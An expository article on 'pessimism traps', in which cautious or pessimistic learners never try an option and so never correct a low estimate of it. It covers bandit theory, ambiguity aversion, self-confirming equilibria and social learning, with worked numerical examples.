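# When excess caution stops an AI system from ever correcting its own misconceptions

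## How a learner can be wrong and never find out

A learner is in a pessimism trap when its low estimate of an option keeps it from trying that option, so it never gets the evidence that could correct the estimate. Any person or machine that learns what an option is worth only by choosing it can fall into the trap. Many AI systems learn this way. A recommendation system, for example, finds out whether readers like an article by showing it to them. Caution seems to make the trap more likely, and developers deliberately build caution into AI systems, for instance by training language models to refuse some requests and to answer some questions with "I don't know". There are good reasons for this, but a system that holds back doesn't find out what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

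### Belief, action, evidence

What a learner believes about its options decides which one it picks, the pick decides what it observes, and the observations are all it has for revising its beliefs. An error can go round this loop indefinitely. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor, who sees the effects of the treatments prescribed and never the effects of the treatments withheld. If the doctor wrongly thinks a drug useless, no patient gets the drug, no patient recovers on it, and after twenty years the case notes still fit the belief perfectly. In Foster and Rakhlin's words, "there is no way to learn about the options one does not try". (Economists call the stable version of this, in which everyone acts sensibly on beliefs that their own conduct never puts to the test, a self-confirming equilibrium.)

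A weather forecaster sees the weather whatever the forecast was, so a forecaster with a wrong idea about coastal fog gets a correction every foggy morning. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this full feedback and gives the example of an investor who buys one stock but can still see the prices of all the others. A news site has only bandit feedback, because it learns whether a visitor clicked on the headline it showed and nothing about the headlines it left out. A seller's feedback falls in between. When a customer turns down a price, the seller can infer that the customer would also have refused any higher price, but doesn't learn whether the customer would have accepted a lower one.

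The standard model of the doctor's predicament is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A learner faces several options, or "arms", picks one in each round, and sees the reward of that arm only. The usual score is regret, the total reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm pays μ* on average and the arm picked in round t pays μ(t), then after T rounds

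Regret(T) = (μ* − μ(1)) + (μ* − μ(2)) + … + (μ* − μ(T)).

A learner that permanently settles on an inferior arm loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With good bandit algorithms, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A greedy learner always picks the option with the best current estimate. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that following the option with the best record so far is optimal when the learner sees every option's payoff afterwards and the payoffs come from a fixed random process. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) adds that the greedy learner's total regret then stays below a fixed bound however long it plays. This guarantee no longer holds if the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. It then needs to explore, which means choosing options for what it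 will learn from them and not only for their expected reward.

### The smallest example

Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, describe a simple case with two actions. The left action always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right one always gives 1. A greedy learner starts with an estimate of 0 for each, breaks the tie at random, and updates its estimate only for the action it took. If it happens to go left first, its estimate for left rises to 0.1 while its estimate for right stays at 0, so it goes left in every later round and never corrects its estimate for right. With probability one half, then, the learner gets 0.9 less than it could have in every round, a regret of 0.9T over T rounds.

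The learner used its evidence correctly, since left really is worth 0.1. The fault lies in its starting values. No reward here falls below 0, so an estimate of 0 is the worst the learner could assume about an action it has not tried. Rashid and colleagues point out that neural networks initialized in the usual ways start with estimates near zero anyway. In a task where all rewards are positive, a system can therefore be pessimistic even if no designer intended it.

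Their remedy is a bonus for unfamiliarity. Instead of comparing the bare estimates Q, the learner compares

Q + C / (N + 1)^M,

where N counts how often it has taken the action and C and M are constants. Put both constants at 1 and run the example again. Each action starts at 0 + 1 = 1. The learner goes left, and left now scores 0.1 + 1/2 = 0.6, while right still scores 1. So in the second round it goes right, gets 1, and right scores 1.5. From then on the score for right never drops below 1, left stays at 0.6, and the learner has found the better action at a total cost of 0.9, paid once. A learner that treats unfamiliar options as better than its evidence strictly supports is an optimistic learner. The bonus has to reach actions the learner has not yet taken, though. Some systems add a reward for novelty only after the fact, and here that merely raises the estimate of whichever action came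 first.

### Errors that last and errors that don't

If the learner had instead overestimated left, valuing it at 5, it would have gone left, received 0.1, and corrected its mistake. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies this asymmetry, known as the "hot stove effect". Learners return to options they overrate and discover the error, but they avoid options they underrate. The bias arises even when they only partly avoid an option. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. It then averages all its samples. Across many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of them end up below zero. This milder bias fades as the learner takes more samples, but a learner that stops sampling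 altogether never corrects its error.

*Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2015) shows that even a learner following the best possible policy can get stuck with a false belief. In its example, a fox finds burrows that each hold either a rabbit (worth +1) or a badger (−1). A quarter of the burrows hold badgers in good country and three quarters do in bad country, and the fox starts out thinking the two kinds of country equally likely. If it leaves a burrow alone, it gains nothing and learns nothing. Meacham and Bergstrom computed the best possible policy, which with these numbers is to dig until the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits. At that point the odds are nine to one that it is in bad country, and it never digs again.

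Even in good country, a fox has about a one-in-nine chance of eventually hitting such a streak. The simulation closely matches this. After twenty burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in good country wrongly thought it bad, while only 0.2% of those in bad country wrongly thought it good. The over-hopeful foxes kept digging and met enough badgers to correct their mistake. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves a similar result for a learner that follows the Gittins index, the optimal rule for bandit problems in which later rewards count for less. When the bad outcome is rare enough for the risk to be worth taking, such a learner either experiments for ever and learns that outcome's true probability, or stops and overestimates it.

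The evidence from people is more mixed. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, each with about 300 participants, who drew balls from two bags with identical contents. A rigged start made one bag look better, and participants then had 84 free draws. The false belief faded until it was no longer statistically detectable when participants were playing for gains, but when they were playing to avoid losses, it persisted in the group for whom losses were rare. That group perceived a gap of about 9 percentage points between the bags at first and 7 at the end. This fits the idea that people explore less when exploring might hurt, but the matching group in the gains experiment ended at 4 points, and a difference between 4 and 7 across separate experiments is weak evidence for a general law.

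### Three kinds of caution

"Caution" covers several policies, which keep a learner from getting evidence in different ways. One is pessimism, which means rating each option at or near the lowest value the evidence allows. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a pessimistic learner rates an untried action at 0. The greedy learner in the two-action example does the same, but only because of the values it happened to start with.

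Abstention means declining to act or answer. If the same learner can abstain in any round for a sure reward of 0.05, it always will, because it estimates both actions at 0. Each time, it gets 0.95 less than the better action would give. It is worse off than the learner stuck on the left, which at least found out what left was worth. Feedback that arrives only when the learner acts is called censored feedback.

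A learner can also refuse to fall below a baseline policy, an existing way of acting whose performance people know to be acceptable. Suppose that going left is established practice, and that the learner's reward must never drop below 0.1 in any round. The learner then cannot try going right, because it has not ruled out a reward of 0 there. The rule restricts the learner's choices without changing its estimates. Even if it estimated the reward for going right to be as high as 0.8, the rule would forbid the trial as long as 0 remained possible.

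The example favours exploration because nothing in it can go badly wrong. Trying the other action loses 0.9 once, while never trying it loses 0.9 every round. In the basic model that Hartline reviews, a choice affects only the current round's payoff. Meacham and Bergstrom likewise assume that badgers hurt but never kill. In an irreversible environment, where some mistakes can never be undone, a single trial may destroy the learner and so end its learning. Trying everything once is therefore bad advice when an option could be fatal, as with wild mushrooms.

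### Where the name comes from

The term "pessimism trap" also has a social meaning. Morton (2022), in *Resisting Pessimism Traps*, writes about members of marginalized groups who consider an ambitious goal, such as a demanding career, and find that the evidence does not favour their success. If a less risky and still worthwhile alternative exists, giving up can be rational. But each person who gives up adds to the evidence for pessimism, for herself and for others who later face the same choice. Morton doubts that believing in oneself against the evidence is a general solution, because people who commit to long and difficult goals without watching for signs of failure miss other opportunities. When Morton appeared on the radio programme Philosophy Talk's *Is Optimism Rational?* (2022), the co-host Ray Briggs said that you can't learn whether you can act by reading about the theatre, only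 by trying, and that a confirmed pessimist won't try.

Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions*, turned this account into mathematics by way of the information cascade, an older model from economics. People choose one after another between A and B. A is better, but nobody knows that. Each person gets a private hint, correct with probability p (above one half), and sees what everyone before chose but not how they fared. While the counts for A and B differ by at most one, the sensible thing is to follow one's own hint. Once B leads by two, the record outweighs any single hint, so even a person whose hint favours A should choose B. So should everyone after that, because these later choices no longer carry any information. The formula that Blum and colleagues derive for the chance of ending up in the wrong cascade simplifies to

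(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

With hints that are right 60% of the time, this comes to about 31%, and on average fewer than four people have chosen before a cascade, right or wrong, starts. A government can break a wrong cascade by subsidizing A, but the subsidy has to be the right size to make people go back to following their hints. If it is too generous, everyone takes A for the money, and people who choose later learn nothing from those choices. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the years of investment and the risk of an ambitious choice, which are a large part of what Morton was describing.

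Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, keeps to this social sense, in which predecessors influence people towards less ambitious goals. The single-learner sense differs in two ways. First, each person in the cascade model chooses once, and the private information of those who copy others is lost. A lone learner chooses repeatedly and copies nobody, but it does not see the reward of the option it avoids. Second, Morton's pessimists may be right about their chances, whereas a single learner in a pessimism trap is wrong about the value of an option.

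### When a false belief matters

A false belief about an option matters only if acting on the truth would have gone better. The learner that chance sent right in the first round collects 1 in every round and never stops believing that left is worth 0. Left actually pays 0.1, but the mistake makes no difference because right still pays more. The participants who went on favouring one of two identical bags also lost nothing by it. The fox that has given up in good country does lose by its mistake, because every burrow it passes is worth 0.5 on average.

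The learner cannot tell from its experience so far which sort of false belief it has. The fox that gave up in good country and the fox that gave up in bad country may have dug up the same rabbits and badgers in the same order, and only more digging would reveal the difference. More digging takes effort, and in an irreversible environment the fox might lose everything. Views on excess caution differ on how much, if anything, a learner should give up or risk to find out whether the options it avoids are as bad as it believes.

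## The view that fear of unknown odds keeps agents in self-confirming errors

One explanation from economics is that a learner may never try an option because it dislikes not knowing the odds. After a thousand rounds, the learner knows the average reward from its usual choice, but its estimate for an untried option could be far too high or far too low. A learner that minds this uncertainty values the untried option less, and so can fall into a pessimism trap. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*.

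### Beliefs that fit the evidence and are still wrong

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory, every player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Pierpaolo Battigalli's 1987 undergraduate dissertation and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) relax only the second condition, requiring beliefs to be correct just about what happens in the course of play. A player can therefore stay wrong forever about what an opponent would have done in a situation that never comes up.

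Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, write out the conditions for a single agent facing an uncertain world. Call each possible set of odds a model. The agent doesn't know which model is true, and spreads its belief over several. An action and a belief form a self-confirming equilibrium when they meet two conditions:

- *Best reply*: no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief.
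- *Confirmed belief*: every model the agent still thinks possible predicts, for the action it takes, the same pattern of observations that the true model produces.

The condition on beliefs covers only the action taken, so the doctor who never prescribes a certain drug meets it easily.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example from monetary policy. A policy maker gets 2 points if unemployment is low and 1 point if inflation is low. Unemployment will in fact be low whatever the policy, so low inflation would earn 3 points. But the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, and expects only 1 point from it. High inflation earns 2 points, as expected. The policy maker therefore keeps inflation high and never sees yearly figures that contradict the belief.

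Such errors last only if no evidence turns up by accident. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an older model by Frank Hahn, in which firms leave their prices alone because they wrongly expect any change to cut their profits. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that real firms could stay wrong in this way. Inflation and rivals' actions keep shifting a firm's real price even when the firm doesn't change what it charges, so it gets evidence about other prices without looking for it.

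Laboratory experiments also provide some evidence of how much untested beliefs cost people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who rejects a stingy offer knows how much money that costs, but a proposer who offers more than necessary could find out the cost only by offering less. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones. In the centipede game, where the joint winnings grow for as long as both players keep going, people who dropped out too early lost seven times as much as those who gave money away at the end. Subjects in such experiments typically play only about ten rounds, however, so the results don't show how long untested beliefs would last. It is also unclear why people didn't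 experiment. They may have feared the unknown odds, or they may have had too few rounds to make a trial worthwhile.

### Putting a price on unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) illustrates it with a version of a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Event A has a probability of one third, and events B and C share the other two thirds in an unknown proportion. If a winning bet pays 10, a person may well prefer betting on A to betting on B, but also prefer betting on "B or C" to betting on "A or C". The person chooses the known odds both times, since A has a probability of one third and "B or C" has a probability of two thirds. No single probability for B can account for both choices, because the first makes sense if B's probability is below one third and the second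 only if it is above one third.

To capture this, Klibanoff and colleagues average in two steps. For each model that the agent thinks possible, take the action's expected payoff under that model. Then average over the models, but put each expected payoff through a function φ first and undo φ at the end. With n models, to which the agent gives probabilities μ(1) to μ(n), the value of action a is

V(a) = φ⁻¹[ μ(1)·φ(U(a,1)) + … + μ(n)·φ(U(a,n)) ],

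where U(a,k) is the expected payoff of a if model k is true. If φ is a straight line, it cancels out and V is the ordinary expected payoff. Economists call such an agent ambiguity neutral. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as payoffs rise, disagreement between the models lowers V. When every model gives the same expected payoff, V equals that payoff whatever the shape of φ. The 2015 theorem rests on this last property.

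The more concave φ is, the more weight V gives to models with low expected payoffs. In the limit, V is the lowest expected payoff among the models still possible. This is the worst-case, or "maxmin", rule from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), and an agent that follows it is the extreme case of a pessimistic learner.

Unlike the worst-case rule, the smooth formula separates what an agent believes (μ) from how much it minds not knowing (φ). Under the worst-case rule, an agent that considers a wider range of models may have less information or may just be more fearful, and an observer can't tell which from its choices. The smooth formula lets us increase the fear while holding the beliefs fixed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the formula a new foundation in axioms about choice, with special attention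 to agents who believe that enough data would reveal the true odds. Agents in a self-confirming equilibrium are often in that position, because they could learn the neglected option's odds by trying it for long enough.

### A game with three places to get stuck

Battigalli and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing among three options. It can stay out and get 1 + ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.5. It can enter a low-stakes game of matching pennies, in which the agent and an opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent gets 2 if they match and 1 if they don't. Or it can enter a high-stakes version that gives it 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. The opponents want to avoid a match. Each round the agent meets a random member of a large population and sees only its own payoff. The payoffs are utilities, so they already account for any dislike of ordinary risk.

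Agents who keep playing one of the matching games learn how often the other side shows heads. If they still split between heads and tails, neither choice can be better, so any game that people keep playing settles at half heads and half tails. At that split, the low-stakes game is worth 1.5 a round on average and the high-stakes game 2. With ε set at 0.25, staying outside yields 1.25.

An ambiguity-neutral agent always ends up in the high-stakes game. If it thinks that a share x of the opponents there will show heads, its better choice is worth the larger of 4x and 4(1 − x). That is at least 2 whatever the agent believes, so it always beats 1.5 or 1.25.

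Now take an agent for whom φ is the square root. It has settled in the low-stakes game and learned that it is worth 1.5. It has never seen anyone play the high-stakes game, and thinks it equally likely that all the opponents there show heads and that they all show tails. If it goes in and shows heads, its expected payoff is 4 under one model and 0 under the other, so the value is

(½·√4 + ½·√0)² = 1.

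Showing tails is worth the same. Since 1 is less than 1.5, the agent stays, and loses half a point every round.

The same agent would not stay outside. If it knew nothing about the low-stakes game either, and held the same kind of belief about it, it would value that game at (½·√2 + ½·√1)² ≈ 1.46, more than the 1.25 it gets outside. An agent that judges each option by its worst case does stay outside. As far as it knows, either heads or tails might bring only 1 in the low-stakes game and nothing in the high-stakes game. It collects 1.25 a round forever, never sees an opponent's play, and gives up 0.75 a round compared with the high-stakes game.

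| Option | Value once learned | Untried value, neutral agent | Untried value, square-root agent | Untried value, worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Low stakes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1 |
| High stakes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent can settle on an option if that option's value, once learned, is at least as high as the values the agent assigns to the other two before trying them. The neutral agent can therefore settle only in the high-stakes game, the square-root agent in either matching game, and the worst-case agent in any game.

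The table assumes that the agent gives the two extremes equal probability, and Battigalli and colleagues prove that for a concave φ no other belief makes an untried game look worse. If the square-root agent instead thinks that either three quarters or one quarter of the high-stakes opponents show heads, with equal probability, then showing heads has an expected payoff of 3 or 1. The agent values this at about 1.87, so it leaves the low-stakes game. Moderate aversion therefore keeps this agent in the low-stakes game only if it also takes rather extreme possibilities seriously. The worst-case agent, by contrast, stays because it has no evidence about the high-stakes opponents and so cannot dismiss any possibility.

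Battigalli and colleagues also vary the strength of the aversion gradually, using φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion. With the payoffs above, the low-stakes game becomes a possible resting place once α reaches about 0.26, and the outside option once α reaches about 2.44. Nothing changes between those values. They show that, with any number of matching games, games with lower and lower stakes become possible resting places one after another as α rises, and the outside option comes last.

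### Why more aversion adds equilibria

The theorem generalizes the table. Take any game in which agents observe their own payoffs, and any self-confirming equilibrium of it. If the agents become more averse to ambiguity, the equilibrium remains an equilibrium. New ones may appear, and none disappears. The largest set belongs to agents that follow the worst-case rule. ("More averse" has an exact sense here: an agent with function φ is more averse than one with function ψ if φ is an increasing, concave function of ψ.)

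The proof fits on one line. Let s* be the option in use, s any other option, ψ the bolder attitude and φ the more fearful one, and keep the beliefs the same. Then

V_φ(s*) = U(s*) = V_ψ(s*) ≥ V_ψ(s) ≥ V_φ(s).

Both equalities hold because the agent has used s* for so long that it knows the option's expected payoff, U(s*). Every model it still thinks possible gives the same figure, so the shape of φ doesn't affect the option's value. The first inequality holds because the bolder agent was content with s*. The last inequality holds because extra concavity can lower the value of an option whose expected payoff is still uncertain, but never raise it. An agent that was content with s* therefore has at least as much reason to stay with it when it becomes more averse.

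The argument requires that agents observe their payoffs. Otherwise, long use would not show them what the familiar option is worth, so greater aversion to unknown odds could lower their valuation of it too, and the theorem can fail. Aversion also matters only if what agents observe depends on what they choose. A weather forecaster, for example, sees the same weather whatever they forecast. Battigalli and colleagues prove that when agents observe their payoffs and get the same information about other agents whatever they do, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, however averse the agents are.

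The theorem identifies which outcomes are possible but doesn't give their probabilities. Nash equilibria remain possible at any level of ambiguity aversion, so even the worst-case agent will stay in the high-stakes game if it starts there and learns the odds. The example also assumes that the agent can't commit to acting on a coin flip. An agent that could commit to entering the high-stakes game and letting the flip determine what it showed would average 2 against any opponents. Battigalli and colleagues exclude this because an ambiguity-averse agent may no longer want to follow the result once it has seen the coin land. A machine that enforced the result would remove the trap in this game.

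According to Bocconi University's account of the 2015 paper, aversion to unknown odds also makes an equilibrium harder to disturb by changing incentives, for example with a small change in taxes. The matching game shows this effect. Suppose someone offers a bonus for every round in the high-stakes game. With its belief split evenly between the extremes, the square-root agent will leave the low-stakes game for a bonus of just over 1/6, and once it has learned that the high-stakes game is worth 2, it will stay without a bonus. The worst-case agent counts only on the bonus, so it needs more than 1.5 to switch. Battigalli applies this to governments, which learn the risks only of the policies they adopt and will tend to stick to those policies if they or their voters dislike unknown risks.

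### The value of finding out

An obvious objection is that these agents give no weight to information. The best-reply condition compares only current-round payoffs, though a trial now could improve every later choice. For example, the square-root agent in the low-stakes game believes that the high-stakes opponents either all show heads or all show tails. If it were right, a single high-stakes round would reveal which, and it could then collect 4 in every later round instead of 1.5. It would give up at most 1.5 to find out, so if it cared much about later rounds, it would surely try the high-stakes game.

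The reply is that the agent eventually stops experimenting. Battigalli and Lanzani consider an ambiguity-neutral agent that values future payoffs, discounts them at a fixed rate, and initially gives the true model some positive probability. They prove that, leaving aside ties between actions, its actions and beliefs converge with probability 1 to a self-confirming equilibrium. The beliefs converge because an agent that updates correctly expects tomorrow's probability for a model to equal today's on average, and a bounded sequence with this property must converge. Once the beliefs have converged, the agent learns nothing more from its current action. It still prefers that action to every alternative, even after counting what it could learn from the others, so the action must also be the best choice when only the current round counts.

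Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, extend the result to agents averse to ambiguity. They also argue that this aversion tends to stifle experimentation while the agent is learning. An agent that observes only its own payoffs can expect to learn only from actions whose payoff odds it doesn't know, and an ambiguity-averse agent dislikes those actions.

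So the objection doesn't affect the account of where learning stops. It does make it harder to infer how often agents get stuck from the size of the equilibrium set. A learner that values information may escape many of the states in which a short-sighted one would remain, and it will escape more of them the more patient it is. A little concern for the future may not be enough, though. Fudenberg and Levine simulated agents choosing between a familiar arm and a new one that the agents wrongly expected to be worse. When the agents valued each round at half the one before, they never tried the new arm.

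A small example from Battigalli and Lanzani separates the effects of fear and luck. Going Up pays 2 for certain. Going Down pays 3 or 0, and the agent knows that the chance of a 3 is either one half, which makes Down worth 1.5 on average, or five sixths, which makes it worth 2.5. Going Up teaches the agent nothing about Down's odds, so once it prefers Up it never changes its mind. Suppose the better odds are the true ones and the agent considers only the current round. A worst-case agent values Down at 1.5 and never tries it. A neutral agent tries Down if it gives the worse odds a probability below 50%. For the square-root agent the limit is about 47%, so moderate aversion hardly matters in this example, where the two possible odds are fairly close.

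Bad luck alone can lead the neutral agent into the same error. Suppose the agent starts by giving the bad odds a probability of 40%. It then values Down at 2.1 and chooses it. With probability one sixth, it gets a 0, which lowers its estimate of Down's value to about 1.83. It then chooses Up in every later round, losing half a point per round on average.

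## The view that any learner that does not explore on purpose can get stuck

The neutral agent had no fear of unknown odds, yet it never went down again after drawing an unlucky 0 from Going Down. Research on bandit problems and general reinforcement learning supports the broader view that a learner can fall into a pessimism trap even without such fear or any mistake in its reasoning, if it tries an option only when that option already looks best. There are two proofs of this. In one, the learner has bad luck with its early evidence. In the other, it starts from a bad prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has seen anything.

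### Five trials of a better option

Suppose a learner can choose between a safe option with a known reward of 0.5 per round and a risky option that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky option is better by 0.1 per round on average, but the learner has to estimate its value from the five times it has tried it. It will keep choosing the risky option unless its estimate falls below 0.5. A greedy learner uses the average of the five results as its estimate. A pessimistic learner subtracts 0.2 from that average because five trials are not many.

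| Wins in five trials | Probability | Greedy estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.087 | 0.2 or less | 0 or less |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 1 | 0.8 |

The greedy learner drops the risky option at once if it has won no more than twice, which happens with probability 0.32. The pessimistic learner also drops it after three wins, so it does so at once with probability 0.66. A learner that drops the risky option never returns to it, because the safe option yields no evidence about the risky one, and it loses 0.1 in every later round.

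A learner that keeps the risky option through the first five trials can still drop it after a later losing streak. The greedy learner's total probability of dropping it at some point is 0.53, though after a few hundred trials its average has settled near 0.6 and it is unlikely to drop the option after that. A pessimistic learner that always subtracts 0.2 is certain to drop the risky option eventually, because its estimate approaches 0.4, which is too low to keep the option. If the deduction shrinks as the trials add up, the learner has a chance of keeping the better option. More evidence at the start helps both learners. With twenty initial trials instead of five, the greedy learner drops the risky option at once with probability 0.13, and a pessimistic learner with a deduction of 0.1 does so with probability 0.40.

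### Estimates inside a confidence interval

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that failures of this kind are general. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review, buy one of two products and leave a review. Each customer cares only about their own purchase, so together they behave like a single learner that remembers everything but considers only the current round. Each product satisfies a buyer with a fixed, unknown probability, and the first customer can already read N reviews of each product.

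The theorem covers many ways of reading those reviews. If a product has n reviews and a share m of them are favourable, a customer may estimate its quality at any value between

m − √(η/n) and m + √(η/n),

cut off at 0 and 1. The number η sets the width of this confidence interval. With η at 0, every customer is greedy. With η at 2 and 50 reviews, the interval reaches 0.2 to either side of the average, and an interval built this way contains the true value at least 96% of the time. A pessimist uses the bottom of the interval and an optimist the top. Customers may also favour one product, give more weight to recent reviews or pick a value at random, and they need not all follow the same rule. (In the five-trial example, the deduction of 0.2 corresponds to an η of 0.2, which gives a deduction of 0.1 after twenty trials.)

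Banihashem and colleagues then show that, with probability at least e^(−Cη), no customer ever buys the better product. Here C is an unspecified constant that does not depend on how many customers arrive. The full bound also falls as N rises, and does so quickly once there are enough starting reviews to tell the two products apart. If the better product is better by Δ and this failure has probability p, the expected regret over T customers is at least p·Δ·T, so it grows in proportion to the number of customers.

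Widening the interval makes this guaranteed minimum exponentially smaller but never zero, so with any fixed η, however large, some share of learners gets stuck for good. For customers who are all optimists, Banihashem and colleagues prove a matching upper bound, so their failures become exponentially rare as η rises. This explains why UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, in effect raises η in step with the logarithm of T. Its regret grows only like the logarithm of T.

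### How a bad start becomes permanent

The proof combines two unlucky events. In one, the N starting reviews of the better product average below some level a. In the other, the worse product's average never falls below a higher level b, however many reviews it collects. Suppose that b exceeds a by more than 2√(η/N). Then even the most generous customer values the better product at no more than a + √(η/N), while even the harshest values the worse product at no less than b − √(η/N), which is still higher. The first customer therefore buys the worse product. Every later customer does the same, because nobody adds a review of the better product and its average doesn't change.

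We still need to show that both events have a positive probability. A bad average over a fixed number of reviews clearly does. An average can also stay above a level forever if that level is below the true mean, because the average is most likely to fall below it early on, when there are few reviews. For example, a fair coin has at least a 19% chance of never showing a running share of heads below 40%. The two events concern different products and are independent, so the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities, which is also positive.

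Specialists had long known a cruder version of the argument. If each arm has a single starting sample, the better arm may return 0 and the worse one 1, and a greedy learner will never try the better arm again. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.2. But if the better arm has twenty starting samples, the chance that all of them are 0 is about one in 90 million, which would hardly justify designing algorithms around it. Banihashem and colleagues derive a minimum probability of getting stuck for greedy learners that shrinks far more slowly. With N starting samples per arm, it is proportional to 1/√N as long as the gap between the arms is small compared with 1/√N, so four times as much starting data only halves it.

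### Pessimists and a few optimists

Pessimism does not help at any level. If all the customers are pessimists, even to different degrees, the probability of failure has a lower bound of the same form as for greedy customers, again proportional to 1/√N when the gap is small. Here η does not appear in the exponent, but N must be large enough relative to the highest η in the population.

This is consistent with the five-trial example, in which pessimism raised the probability of immediate failure from 0.32 to 0.66, because the theorem gives only a lower bound, and both probabilities can lie above it. The two unlucky events in the proof trap greedy and pessimistic customers alike, since pessimism lowers the estimate for the neglected product, which has no more reviews than the other, at least as much as it lowers the other estimate. But a pessimist can also get stuck in ways that the proof doesn't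 count. In the example, two wins or fewer trap both learners, while three wins trap only the pessimist.

The example illustrates the theorem but is not strictly a case of it. The theorem concerns two unknown options with the same number of starting samples, and it requires at least 83 samples of each when the success rates are 0.5 and 0.6 and η is 0.2. Banihashem and colleagues have a separate result for fewer samples, in which a limited number of customers may buy the better product before everyone abandons it.

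Their simulations indicate that pessimism makes failure more likely. They set the success rates of two arms at 0.55 and 0.45, and then at 0.51 and 0.49. They ran each kind of learner 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds and counted the runs in which it chose only the worse arm from a given round to the end. A substantial share of runs failed in this way. Optimists failed least often and pessimists most often, with greedy learners in between. More strongly optimistic learners failed less often, but some still failed over 10,000 rounds. The runs were finite, so the claim that a learner can get stuck permanently rests on the proof.

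A small share of optimists makes a large difference. Suppose that each customer is an optimist with probability q, while the others may be as pessimistic as the interval allows. For a given gap between the products, the regret is then at most of the order of

T·e^(−Cη) + η/q.

The share q appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow with T unless η does. Cutting the optimists from 10% of customers to 1% makes that term ten times as large and leaves the first unchanged. The optimists buy the better product often enough to establish its quality, and the pessimists, who read the same reviews, start buying it too. Having 10% optimists is equivalent to having a single learner that is optimistic in a random 10% of rounds. The optimists still need a large η, because otherwise the first term remains and they can all give up on the better product too.

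### Correct beliefs and longer plans

These failures can occur even when customers use more than averages. Banihashem and colleagues also consider customers who start with a correct prior, which includes whatever else is known about the products, and update it perfectly. If product A has an expected quality of 0.6 and product B one of 0.5, there is still a probability of at least 0.1 that nobody ever buys B.

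To prove this, let Z be the expected advantage of A over B given the reviews so far, which starts at 0.1. We follow Z until the first purchase of B, or until the last customer if nobody buys B. Correct updating moves Z up or down but leaves it unchanged on average, so its average at the stopping point is still 0.1. At that point, Z is at most 0 if somebody has bought B and at most 1 if nobody has. The average can therefore be 0.1 only if the probability that nobody buys B is at least 0.1.

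Often this does no harm, because B may well be worse. But if the prior gives B a reasonable chance of being excellent however good A is, then B is better in some of the cases where nobody tries it, so regret again grows in proportion to time.

These customers still think only about a single purchase. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give each person several rounds in a row. One of their examples is a user who tries a few ways of prompting an AI system, keeps the best result and shares the experience with others. Such a user has a reason to test a doubtful option early, because a success would benefit them in the remaining rounds. In the paper's main model, where each attempt has a small cost, learning still fails with positive probability for any fixed number of rounds per user, even with thousands of users. Once the evidence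 against an option is bad enough, even a few successes in a row would not make it look best, so no user has a reason to try it. The lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as each user gets more rounds, but how fast the actual probability shrinks is an open question.

In some problems, a greedy learner cannot get stuck. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly which ones, for learners that choose among a finite set of possible reward patterns that includes the true one. They are the problems without a "decoy", a false pattern whose best arm is really inferior but which gives the correct expected reward for that arm. In the five-trial example, "risky pays 0.4, safe pays 0.5" is a decoy, since a learner with that belief will choose the safe option and receive the average reward it expects. If a decoy exists, then for some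 starting data a greedy learner has a positive probability of settling on the decoy's best arm for ever. If none exists, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time. For example, there is no decoy when the learner knows that the average payoffs of two arms add up to 1. If the worse arm pays 0.4, the learner will discover this by playing it for long enough, infer that the other pays 0.6, and correct its error.

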